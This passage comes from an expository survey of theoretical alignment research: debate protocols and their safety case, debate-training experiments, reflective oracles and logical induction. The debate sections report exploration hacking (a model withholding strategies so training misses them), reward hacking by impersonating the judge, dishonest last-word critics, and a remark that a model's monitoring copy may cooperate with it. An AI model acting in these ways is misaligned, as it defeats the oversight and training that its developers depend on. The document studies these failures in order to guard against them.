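- Against any prover, some estimator of limited size keeps the payoff below s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where s is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is as small as one likes, at the price of a larger estimator.

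A prover that often gives wrong answers therefore gets less reward than it could by being honest. The second bound doesn't need stability, so the protocol fails safely when stability is missing. If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, it loses, and the debate is useless for that question but not dangerous.

The researchers conclude that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can.

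The conditions are strict. Suppose an argument has five levels and each claim rests on ten pieces of evidence, five of which would have to fail to overturn the claim (ρ = 2). The honest payoff is then 1/64. To guarantee that 95% of answers are correct (ε = 0.01), the prover's knowledge and the argument's stability may each fail on at most one question in 6,400. The players must also be within 1/6,400 of their best payoffs, even though the last round alone can be worth almost 1.

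### An efficient strategy that nobody knows how to build

The original theorem showed that an honest winning strategy exists, but using it might take more computation than the debater could perform. The new theorem shows that an efficient honest winning strategy exists. With q subclaims per claim and questions of n bits, the estimator needs a circuit on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² gates, which is polynomial for fixed q. Each gate may call the prover.

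In the example with ten subclaims and five levels, the formula gives about 10^22 gates for a question of 1,000 bits, leaving out an unspecified constant. The whole argument has only 100,000 claims at its lowest level, so checking them all would take far less computation. Each extra level multiplies the estimator's gate count by about four and the number of claims by ten, so the protocol eventually needs less computation than checking every claim, but on these figures only for arguments more than 50 levels deep. The formula gives an upper bound, and a trained estimator might need far fewer gates. The protocol also saves human effort at any depth, because each debate needs only one human judgement.

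The proof constructs the estimator by starting with equal probabilities for all combinations. As long as some small test can distinguish these probabilities from the true ones, the construction adjusts them slightly in the direction that defeats the test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this must stop after a limited number of corrections, so the resulting circuit is small. But they point out that the procedure "cannot be run", because each correction uses the true answers, which take exponential computation to obtain. So although the proof shows that such an estimator exists, developers have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

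The main theorem's first proof was also wrong, because the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it with a new definition. A developer who had relied on the earlier version would have had to check whether the new assumption still fitted their system.

### A safety case based on debate

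In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show besides the theorem. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

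| What the developer must show | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Efficient models at an approximate equilibrium exist | A mathematical proof |
| Training has settled down | Shrinking improvements and plausible outputs |
| It has settled close to the global equilibrium | No reliable method yet |
| Human judgements contain no large systematic errors | Trial debates, some on questions with known answers |
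| Arguments are stable | None yet |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training during deployment |
| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | Isolation, regular resets and checks on the final paper |

The theorem supplies the first row. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a method for the third row a major gap. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, it might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Training would then appear to have converged, although better strategies remained untried.

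One of their proposed tests is to keep the prover fixed and continue training the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover was probably close to its best play. This resembles the exploitability calculation in poker but is weaker, because further training may miss a reply that a complete search would find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded. That works only if the estimator is strong, since a prover that gives wrong answers can also score well against a weak estimator.

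Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety argument from their sketch yet. In its research agenda, UK AISI treats guarantees of this kind as one part of a safety case, to be combined with evaluations of a model's behaviour and internal workings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have finished it, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch is less open to this objection than most because it prescribes how to train the agent and keep retraining it.

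Even perfect honesty would leave some risks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows that a debater can follow the rules, tell the truth and still put information in the transcript that it should have kept private.

### Debate experiments

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain in a judge's accuracy from training models to debate. The judge couldn't see the text the debaters were arguing about, so part of the gain may have come from the debaters quoting it.

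Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without any training and gave the judge all the information. In five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, one copy of the debater solved programming or logic problems and another acted as critic. Compared with hearing only the solver, hearing both raised the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and showed no effect in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement.

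Training puts more pressure on the judge, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge saw only the solution, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in its solutions, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of them. With a critic that earned whatever reward the solver missed, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

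However, the critic was not honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for defeating them, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. In a separate test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it learned only slowly. This is evidence against the assumption that honesty wins, at least with this judge.

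Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw worse behaviour with different models. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the four-turn version, it first agreed with the solver and then attacked in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. The main plots show one training run per protocol. The researchers blame the rules of the game, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest, so better training under the same rules would probably not have helped.

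It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates training by generating many solutions, critiques and rebuttals and favouring those that score best with the judge. Adding a critic reduced the solver's exploitation of the judge, but optimising the critic made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found instead that fixed critics did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's evidence is also limited, because its main experiments used only 28 questions and far weaker optimisation than real training. If a fixed critic is enough, the gains come from giving the judge a second opinion, and the equilibrium theory explains little of the improvement.

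Kenton and colleagues did look for signs of convergence by pitting each solver against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. They saw no clear improvement on either side after about 40% of the training steps, and no obvious cycles. This supports the second row of the safety case's table but can't support the third, because the test included only strategies that training had already found.

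Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near zero or below. The subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation, that the prover hardly learned, since it stayed almost identical to the model they started with. They acknowledge that their models were small and their debates shallow. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

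## Reflective oracles: agents that can reason about each other

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator may query copies of the prover while computing its probabilities. If the prover could also query copies of the estimator, each query would trigger another and neither model would ever answer. Nash's theorem avoids this regress because it doesn't specify how players predict each other's actions.

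In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted a theory in which an agent's opponents are an ordinary part of its environment, like rocks or clouds. They illustrate the difficulty with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time and a copy of each other's source code. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, both run forever.

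A cleverer method of prediction can't work for both players either. Suppose the first program will choose heads. If the second predicts this, it chooses tails. But if the first predicts that, it chooses tails too, which contradicts the assumption. This is a diagonal argument, which refutes a supposed perfect predictor by constructing a case that does the opposite of what it predicts. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any given ordinary program ever stops. It doesn't help, because players who consult it are no longer ordinary programs, and in general it can't predict them.

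### The grain of truth problem

Players who learn about each other from experience face a similar difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever without knowing each other's strategies. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes's rule after every round, and always plays a best reply to their current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if every prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the others' actual strategies positive probability.

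The grain of truth can be tiny. If a player's prior gives the true strategy a one-in-a-million chance, the player's total log loss over the entire infinite game is at most 20 bits higher than that of someone who knew the strategy from the start. But if the prior gives the true strategy zero probability, updating by Bayes's rule can never raise it.

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. Small classes with this property are easy to find. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, and then defect forever, including the strategy that never defects first. A best reply to any beliefs about this class is also in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*,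 point out that the class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

Large classes fail for other reasons. There are uncountably many strategies, so no prior can give each a positive probability. The computable strategies are countable, but the best reply to a mixture of them all is typically not computable, so a player who considers only computable opponents assigns zero probability to an opponent who reasons the same way. Several impossibility theorems suggested that no rich class would work.

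### An oracle that may toss a coin

A reflective oracle answers questions about probabilistic programs, which can toss coins and query the oracle itself. Each query asks whether a given program T outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

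The oracle avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument because it can randomise its answers. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above p = 1/2, then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and the program would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q is exactly 1/2 and the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. With p = 0.3, the same reasoning gives q = 0.7.

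Some programs never output anything. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle may then treat it as outputting 1 with any probability between 0.2 and 0.5.

An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions without simulating the other agents. Let u(1) and u(0) be the expected payoffs of actions 1 and 0, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. It then queries the oracle once about E, with p = 1/2, and takes the action the oracle returns. E may contain the other agents' programs, and theirs may contain E, but every agent stops after a single query.

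In Matching Pennies, with heads as action 1, the first player's program E outputs 1 with probability h, where h is the probability that the second player shows heads. The second player's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − g, where g is the probability that the first player shows heads. The oracle's answers are consistent only when g and h are both 1/2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle correctly answers the queries about their programs.

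### The existence proof

It isn't obvious that one oracle can satisfy all these conditions at once, because its answers change the behaviour of the programs they describe. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. They represent a candidate as an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. For each query, the entry query(T, p) is the probability that the oracle answers yes. For each program T, the entry eval(T) is the supposed probability that T outputs 1. A partly run program counts as a separate program with its own entry.

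Next they define a map f that takes a candidate and returns a set of revised candidates. A revised candidate belongs to the set if it obeys these rules, whose right-hand sides use the old entries:

- The new query(T, p) is 1 if eval(T) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
- If T halts at its next step with output 1 or 0, the new eval(T) is that number.
- If T's next step is an ordinary one that turns it into program N, the new eval(T) is eval(N). If the step is a coin toss, the new entry is the average of eval over the two possible results.
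- If T's next step is an oracle query, the new eval(T) is also an average, weighted by the old probability of each answer.

A candidate that belongs to its own set of revisions is a fixed point. Its eval entries agree with how programs behave when they use its query entries, and vice versa, so it is a reflective oracle. The oracle has freedom over programs that run forever because the rules require only that each step's entry equal the next step's, and any constant satisfies that.

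Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply here because f returns sets and the oracle's answer jumps from no to yes as eval(T) passes p. Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to set-valued maps, and Ky Fan extended Kakutani's version to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. Fan's version guarantees a fixed point under three conditions.

1. The space of candidates is compact and convex. An infinite product of closed intervals is compact, and the average of two lists of numbers between 0 and 1 is another such list.
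2. Every set that f returns is non-empty, closed and convex. Each rule either fixes an entry or leaves the whole interval open, so this holds. It would fail if the oracle had to give a definite yes or no at equality, because the average of 0 and 1 would then be missing.
3. The map has a closed graph, so that a limit of permitted revisions is a permitted revision of the limit. Suppose a sequence of candidates converges to one with eval(T) above p. From some point on, every candidate in the sequence also has eval(T) above p, so all the revised answers are 1, and so is their limit.

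The proof answers the economist Ken Binmore's 1987 objection that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal, because a machine can't perfectly predict its opponents while also taking part in the game. Fallenstein and colleagues show that the ideal is consistent if perfect prediction means assigning the correct probabilities and the agents have a suitable oracle.

For a limited set of programs, the oracle's answers can be found by solving a game. If there are n queries, and each program makes at most B oracle calls, all about programs in the set, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give the answers. With ten queries and up to five calls per program, the game has 110 players. Since the agents' queries can also encode a game, a fast general method for finding the answers would also find Nash equilibria quickly, and there is probably no method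 that can do that.

### A search that never confirms its answer

Leike and colleagues describe the 2015 proof as non-constructive and give an explicit search for a reflective oracle. The search lists all possible queries. At level k, it tries tables of approximate answers to the first k queries, with each answer rounded to a multiple of 2^−k. It tests a table by running the programs in those queries for k steps and checking whether their outputs contradict it. If a table passes, the search looks at level k + 1 for a finer table that agrees with it to within the rounding. If no finer table passes, it backtracks.

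Each level has finitely many tables, so the search can backtrack to it only finitely often, and every entry eventually settles. The settled entries form a reflective oracle. This argument requires that the search never run out of tables, which Leike and colleagues establish by citing the 2015 theorem that a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's answers gives a table that passes at every level. The existence theorem therefore guarantees that the search works, much as Hilbert's basis theorem guarantees that Buchberger's algorithm halts.

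Unlike Buchberger's algorithm, this search gives no signal when it has finished. Its result is limit-computable, which means that a program's approximations converge to it, but we never learn how close they are. An entry may stay at 0.9 for a billion steps and then change to 0.1 because a program deep in the list finally produced an output. Failing the test proves a table wrong, but passing shows only that no contradiction has appeared yet. The number of tables also grows quickly, to about 10^30 at level 10.

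Better analysis can't supply the missing error bound. If the program also reported a bound that shrank to zero, anyone could run it until the bound was small enough, and the oracle would be computable. Leike and colleagues note that no reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could compute the oracle's answer about the program's own output to within 1/3 and then output the opposite. Because that program would always give the same output, the oracle's correct answer would be a definite yes or no. An accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell which, so the program would contradict the correct answer.

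Reflective oracles need not solve the halting problem, although they answer questions about programs that may never halt. If an oracle answers yes about a program, the program may output 1, or it may run forever, in which case the answer may be arbitrary. Leike and colleagues prove that no single method can use every reflective oracle to decide which programs halt.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

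The 2016 paper also presented reflective oracles as a solution to the grain of truth problem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to the problem Kalai and Lehrer posed. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers, so this is partly a correction of their own work.

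The new paper's class contains every strategy that a probabilistic program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. This includes all computable strategies and also best replies, because a player can use the oracle to estimate the value of each action and then make a final query to choose between them, even when they are exactly tied.

The remaining step is to find a strategy in the class that can stand in for a prior over the whole class. Ordinary programs can't provide one because they would have to wait for other programs that may never halt. A program with a reflective oracle can find the probability of any output without running the other programs, by querying the oracle and repeatedly halving an interval until the answer is as accurate as it needs. Wyeth and colleagues use this to build a strategy that gives each sequence of moves at least a fixed positive fraction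 of the probability that any given strategy in the class gives it. A player who expects opponents to follow this strategy has a grain of truth about all of them.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that Bayesian players in a known repeated game eventually play almost as they would at an approximate Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know that the others are Bayesian too.

Bayesian players who don't know what game they are playing can play suboptimally forever. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players don't know they are playing Matching Pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always showing heads. But its prior assigns high probability to a world in which any departure from the pattern leads to zero reward forever, so the player never departs from it. The second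 player has a similar prior, so it doesn't experiment either.

Thompson sampling avoids this problem. From time to time, the player samples a hypothesis about its environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues show that when players use limit-computable strategies of this kind in any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1 for every ε > 0, even if the players start out unaware that they have opponents.

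This is weaker than it sounds as a safety property, because it compares a strategy only with the best that is still possible after everything that has happened. An agent that destroys something irreplaceable in its first week of experiments can still count as optimal from the second week on. Both convergence theorems also describe long-run behavior without bounding how long convergence takes.

Convergence also depends on exact ties. A rational player in Matching Pennies randomises only when heads and tails have exactly equal value. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding small random amounts to the payoffs makes such ties almost never occur, and rational players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough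 to make the values exactly equal. The reply is mathematically sound, but real agents estimate payoffs with noise and have no oracle to restore the ties.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent with a reflective oracle can also predict its own behaviour. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, instead plans its future actions as if nothing could interfere with them. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation can flip bits in its memory. A robot built like AIXI would keep returning to the most radioactive room, each time planning to behave properly, whereas one that predicted its own actions could learn that it malfunctions there.

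In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that replaces long-range planning with such predictions. Their analysis assumed that the agent's actual policy was among those it considered possible for itself, but they gave no example in which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues give one, using a reflective oracle. They leave open whether another of the analysis's assumptions holds, about how the agent judges actions it doesn't take.

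That assumption is a serious one. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to reach another island and swims well, but isn't sure it will choose to swim once it is in the water, so it may never jump in and find out. Wyeth offered a theorem that enough self-trust leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but later added a note that the proof is broken and the theorem is probably false as stated.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend self-prediction to agents that assign probabilities to whole universes containing the agents themselves. They also define a new oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of one universal mixture of programs instead of about each program separately. The mixture averages over programs that can query the oracle, so the definition is again circular, and the researchers have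 to prove that a consistent oracle exists. These programs may make only a limited number of queries for each bit of output, which restricts the agents to planning a fixed number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow unlimited planning, and the researchers present the two kinds of oracle as alternatives with different drawbacks.

These agents don't necessarily play Nash equilibria. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. But an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else can treat its choice to cooperate as evidence that an identical copy will cooperate too. So when one copy of a model monitors another, the two may not act as opponents.

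The newest work concerns prediction alone. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by averaging over all programs that might produce it, with more weight on shorter ones. It can fail to learn even a simple rule that covers only part of the sequence. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before, while an adversary chooses the other bits. The adversary can then keep the standard predictor from ever becoming permanently confident in the rule. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a version with a reflective oracle always learns such rules. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The oracle allows the predictor to include this hypothesis in its average.

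Kusum's result comes with a numerical bound. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, including a constant that the paper doesn't specify, the predictor should miss the rule's probability by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times. But nobody can tell from the bound when these errors will occur, or compute the predictor's forecasts to a known accuracy.

### Which oracle?

All these agents must use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. If each of the two cars at the crossing uses a different oracle, under which it goes first, the cars crash every time, even though both oracles are reflective.

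A shared oracle therefore assumes that the players have already settled on one equilibrium, which is often the hardest part of coordination. Wyeth and colleagues say it is "hard to see how" anyone could justify this assumption for separate players. They find it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture or parts of one mind. Wyeth suggests a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle for agents that play against copies of themselves, but had not yet studied one.

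The constructive search doesn't settle the choice either, because the oracle it approaches depends on the order in which it lists the queries and tries the tables. These orders are arbitrary, so two developers who chose different ones could approach different oracles, even with unlimited computing time, without either making a mistake.

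## From a truth predicate that only exists to an algorithm: logical induction

Logicians met the circularity behind reflective oracles decades earlier, in languages that can describe their own sentences. In 1933 Alfred Tarski proved that a language rich enough for basic arithmetic can't define which of its own sentences are true. Suppose it had a predicate True that held of exactly its true sentences. Arithmetic can refer to sentences once each one is given a number, and a technique of Kurt Gödel's then produces a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true". G would be true exactly when it isn't. This contradiction is the ancient liar paradox, and it shows that no such predicate exists.

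A related limit, also from Gödel's work, matters for AI systems that rewrite their own code. Such a system should check that a new version reasons soundly before switching to it. But *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains that a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound. In the most obvious design, each version would therefore have a weaker proof system than the one before.

### Probability in place of truth

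Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round Tarski's theorem at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in Berkeley. MIRI published a draft of their paper in March 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole". Logicians usually either define truth for one language in a richer language, or accept that sentences like G are neither true nor false. In the draft, the four object that the second approach leaves the language unable to express which sentences are undefined, and makes many harmless statements about the language itself undefined too.

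The four researchers replaced truth with a function P that gives every sentence a probability. P must be coherent, which means that theorems get probability 1, refutable sentences get 0, and the probabilities of incompatible sentences add up. The language also contains a symbol for P. The reflection condition is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

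If P assigns φ probability 0.7, then it assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between 0.699 and 0.701, and the same holds for any narrower interval around 0.7. It need not assign probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) is exactly 0.7.

This small allowance is enough to avoid the paradox. Let G now be the sentence "the probability of G is below 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, the reflection condition would give G probability 1, and if P(G) were above 1/2, it would give G probability 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 1/2, where the condition requires only that P assign probability 1 to P(G) being very close to 1/2.

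The existence proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, as the proof for reflective oracles does. It assigns to each coherent P the set of coherent functions Q that describe P correctly, meaning that Q gives probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever it holds. This set is never empty, because the axioms don't restrict the new symbol and adding true statements about P can't create a contradiction. The theorem's other conditions hold for much the same reasons as for reflective oracles, so some P belongs to its own set and describes itself correctly.

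The proof gives no method for computing P, and there can't be one. A program that approximated P to within 1/3 could separate the theorems of arithmetic from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

P also has a stranger defect. It gives probability 1/2 to "the probability of G is below 1/2", but for every ordinary whole number n it gives probability 1 to the probability of G being within 1/n of 1/2. At least half of P's probability must therefore go to versions of arithmetic with infinitely large numbers, where the gap between the probability of G and 1/2 can be infinitely small. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that all of it does. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, P must also give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies an internal version of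 the reflection condition. This is a serious drawback for the original purpose, because an agent that used P would be certain that its own beliefs do not have both of these properties, which were the reason for using P.

### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement that probabilities be coherent at every moment, and in return gives an algorithm. It deals with uncertainty about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. In that theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

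"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence that day. A slow theorem prover publishes results over time, and by day n it might, for example, have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares, and a trader is efficient if it works out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

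A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit. Garrabrant and colleagues value the holdings under every assignment of true and false that is compatible with the theorems published so far. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the theorem is published, and never risks more than a fixed sum.

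Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a trader spends $5 on ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each. Once the theorem prover publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10, even if neither sentence is provable alone. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

### Setting the day's prices

The traders' orders depend on the day's prices, and the algorithm has to choose prices that leave those orders unprofitable. This would be impossible with some traders. For example, a trader could profit at every price on the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" by buying a share when the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another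 must place no order at some price in between.

Each day the algorithm goes through three steps:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that contains every efficient trader. To make this list, it pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and cuts off programs that exceed their limits.
2. It combines them into one large trader. Trader number k appears once for each whole-dollar budget b, with its orders scaled down so that it can't lose more than b dollars, and then multiplied by 2^(−k−b).
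3. It finds prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The third step uses Brouwer's theorem. It defines a map that adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the large trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The map is continuous, so it has a fixed point. There, any share the trader buys must already be priced at $1 and any share it sells must already be priced at $0, since otherwise the map would change the price, so neither trade can make money.

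The fixed point may involve irrational prices, which the algorithm can't write down. Suppose there is one sentence, and at price p the trader buys 1 − 2p² shares, or sells if this is negative. The trader stops trading only at p = 1/√2, but its possible gain at nearby prices is tiny, so some rational price must keep that gain within the limit for day n, which is 2^−n dollars. The algorithm tests rational prices one after another until one passes. On day 10 the limit is about 0.00098 dollars. If the algorithm takes fractions in order of their denominators, 12/17 narrowly fails, with a possible gain of 0.00102 dollars, and the first fraction to pass is 29/41, after about 500 failures.

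This is a generate-and-test search, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it halts. Unlike the search for a reflective oracle, it can also check whether a candidate is a solution, because the test is exact and takes finite time. Such a test is possible because the algorithm needs only approximately stable prices for the finitely many sentences traded that day.

The proof that no trader wins is then short. The large trader gains less than $1 in total, since the daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more. Its members can together lose at most $2. If one of them gained without limit, its fixed share of the large trader would too, and the other members' losses would be too small to keep the total below $1. By the same sums, trader k with budget b can gain up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader, with a budget of $10, that is about 4 × 10^33 dollars, so the market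 can be badly wrong for a very long time before the trader reaches this limit.

### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" but don't specify it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. With 100 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are already more than 10^200 combinations of prices to try.

A cleverer search would help in some cases but probably not in all. For any continuous map F from lists of prices to lists of prices, there could be a trader that orders F(p) − p shares at prices p. Prices that leave this trader almost nothing to gain are nearly a fixed point of F. The market step therefore includes, as a special case, finding approximate Brouwer fixed points, which is PPAD-hard.

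There is also no way to know when a price has settled. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable sentence and any accuracy, a day after which the sentence's price stays that close to $1. The price of every unprovable sentence ends up some distance below $1, so anyone could use the program to decide which sentences are provable, which no algorithm can do.

### Beliefs about itself

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the requirement that no efficient trader exploits the market. Every price converges, since a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent.

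The market can also make good predictions well before proofs are available. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. Once enough outputs are known, the market assigns high probability to "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" by day n, even if running the program on that input takes a million times longer. If no efficient trader can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

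The market's prices for claims about its own prices nearly satisfy the 2013 reflection condition. If a sentence's price on day n lies between a and b, and not too near either, the market assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that the price is in that range. Over time, the required distance from a and b shrinks to zero, and so does the gap between that probability and 1. The price of the sentence "my price on day n is below 80 cents" approaches 80 cents, and no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

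A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Its price for a sentence today is approximately what it expects the price to be at a given later date. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a sentence more than 95% probability, then on that supposition it gives the sentence at least about 95% now, even if it currently considers the sentence unlikely. The later belief deserves no trust when the sentence is a paradoxical one about a future price, so Garrabrant and colleagues soften the supposition in their theorem to change gradually near the threshold.

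A logical inductor can even assign high probability to the consistency of the axioms it reasons from, but only in a limited sense. If those axioms are Peano arithmetic, its probability that no proof of a contradiction is shorter than some enormous computable length approaches 1, but its probability that there is no such proof of any length stays strictly between 0 and 1.

This is much of what the 2013 researchers wanted, and it comes with an algorithm, but the theorems concern infinite sequences of claims. Their guarantees hold from some day onwards, and nobody can calculate which day. A logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if all its prices are changed on any finite number of days, because a finite number of trades can't produce unlimited profit. A system could therefore hold absurd beliefs for its first million days and still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion alone can't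 serve as a safety guarantee for a system that will run for five years.

### Unlimited computing power first

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. The case for developing them anyway rests on an argument about method that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, have made for MIRI's work. According to *MIRI's Approach*, the institute looked for problems that would remain unsolved even in a much easier setting, for example with ample computing power and very simple goals. Soares and Fallenstein's technical agenda for MIRI, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has a section on reasoning under logical uncertainty.

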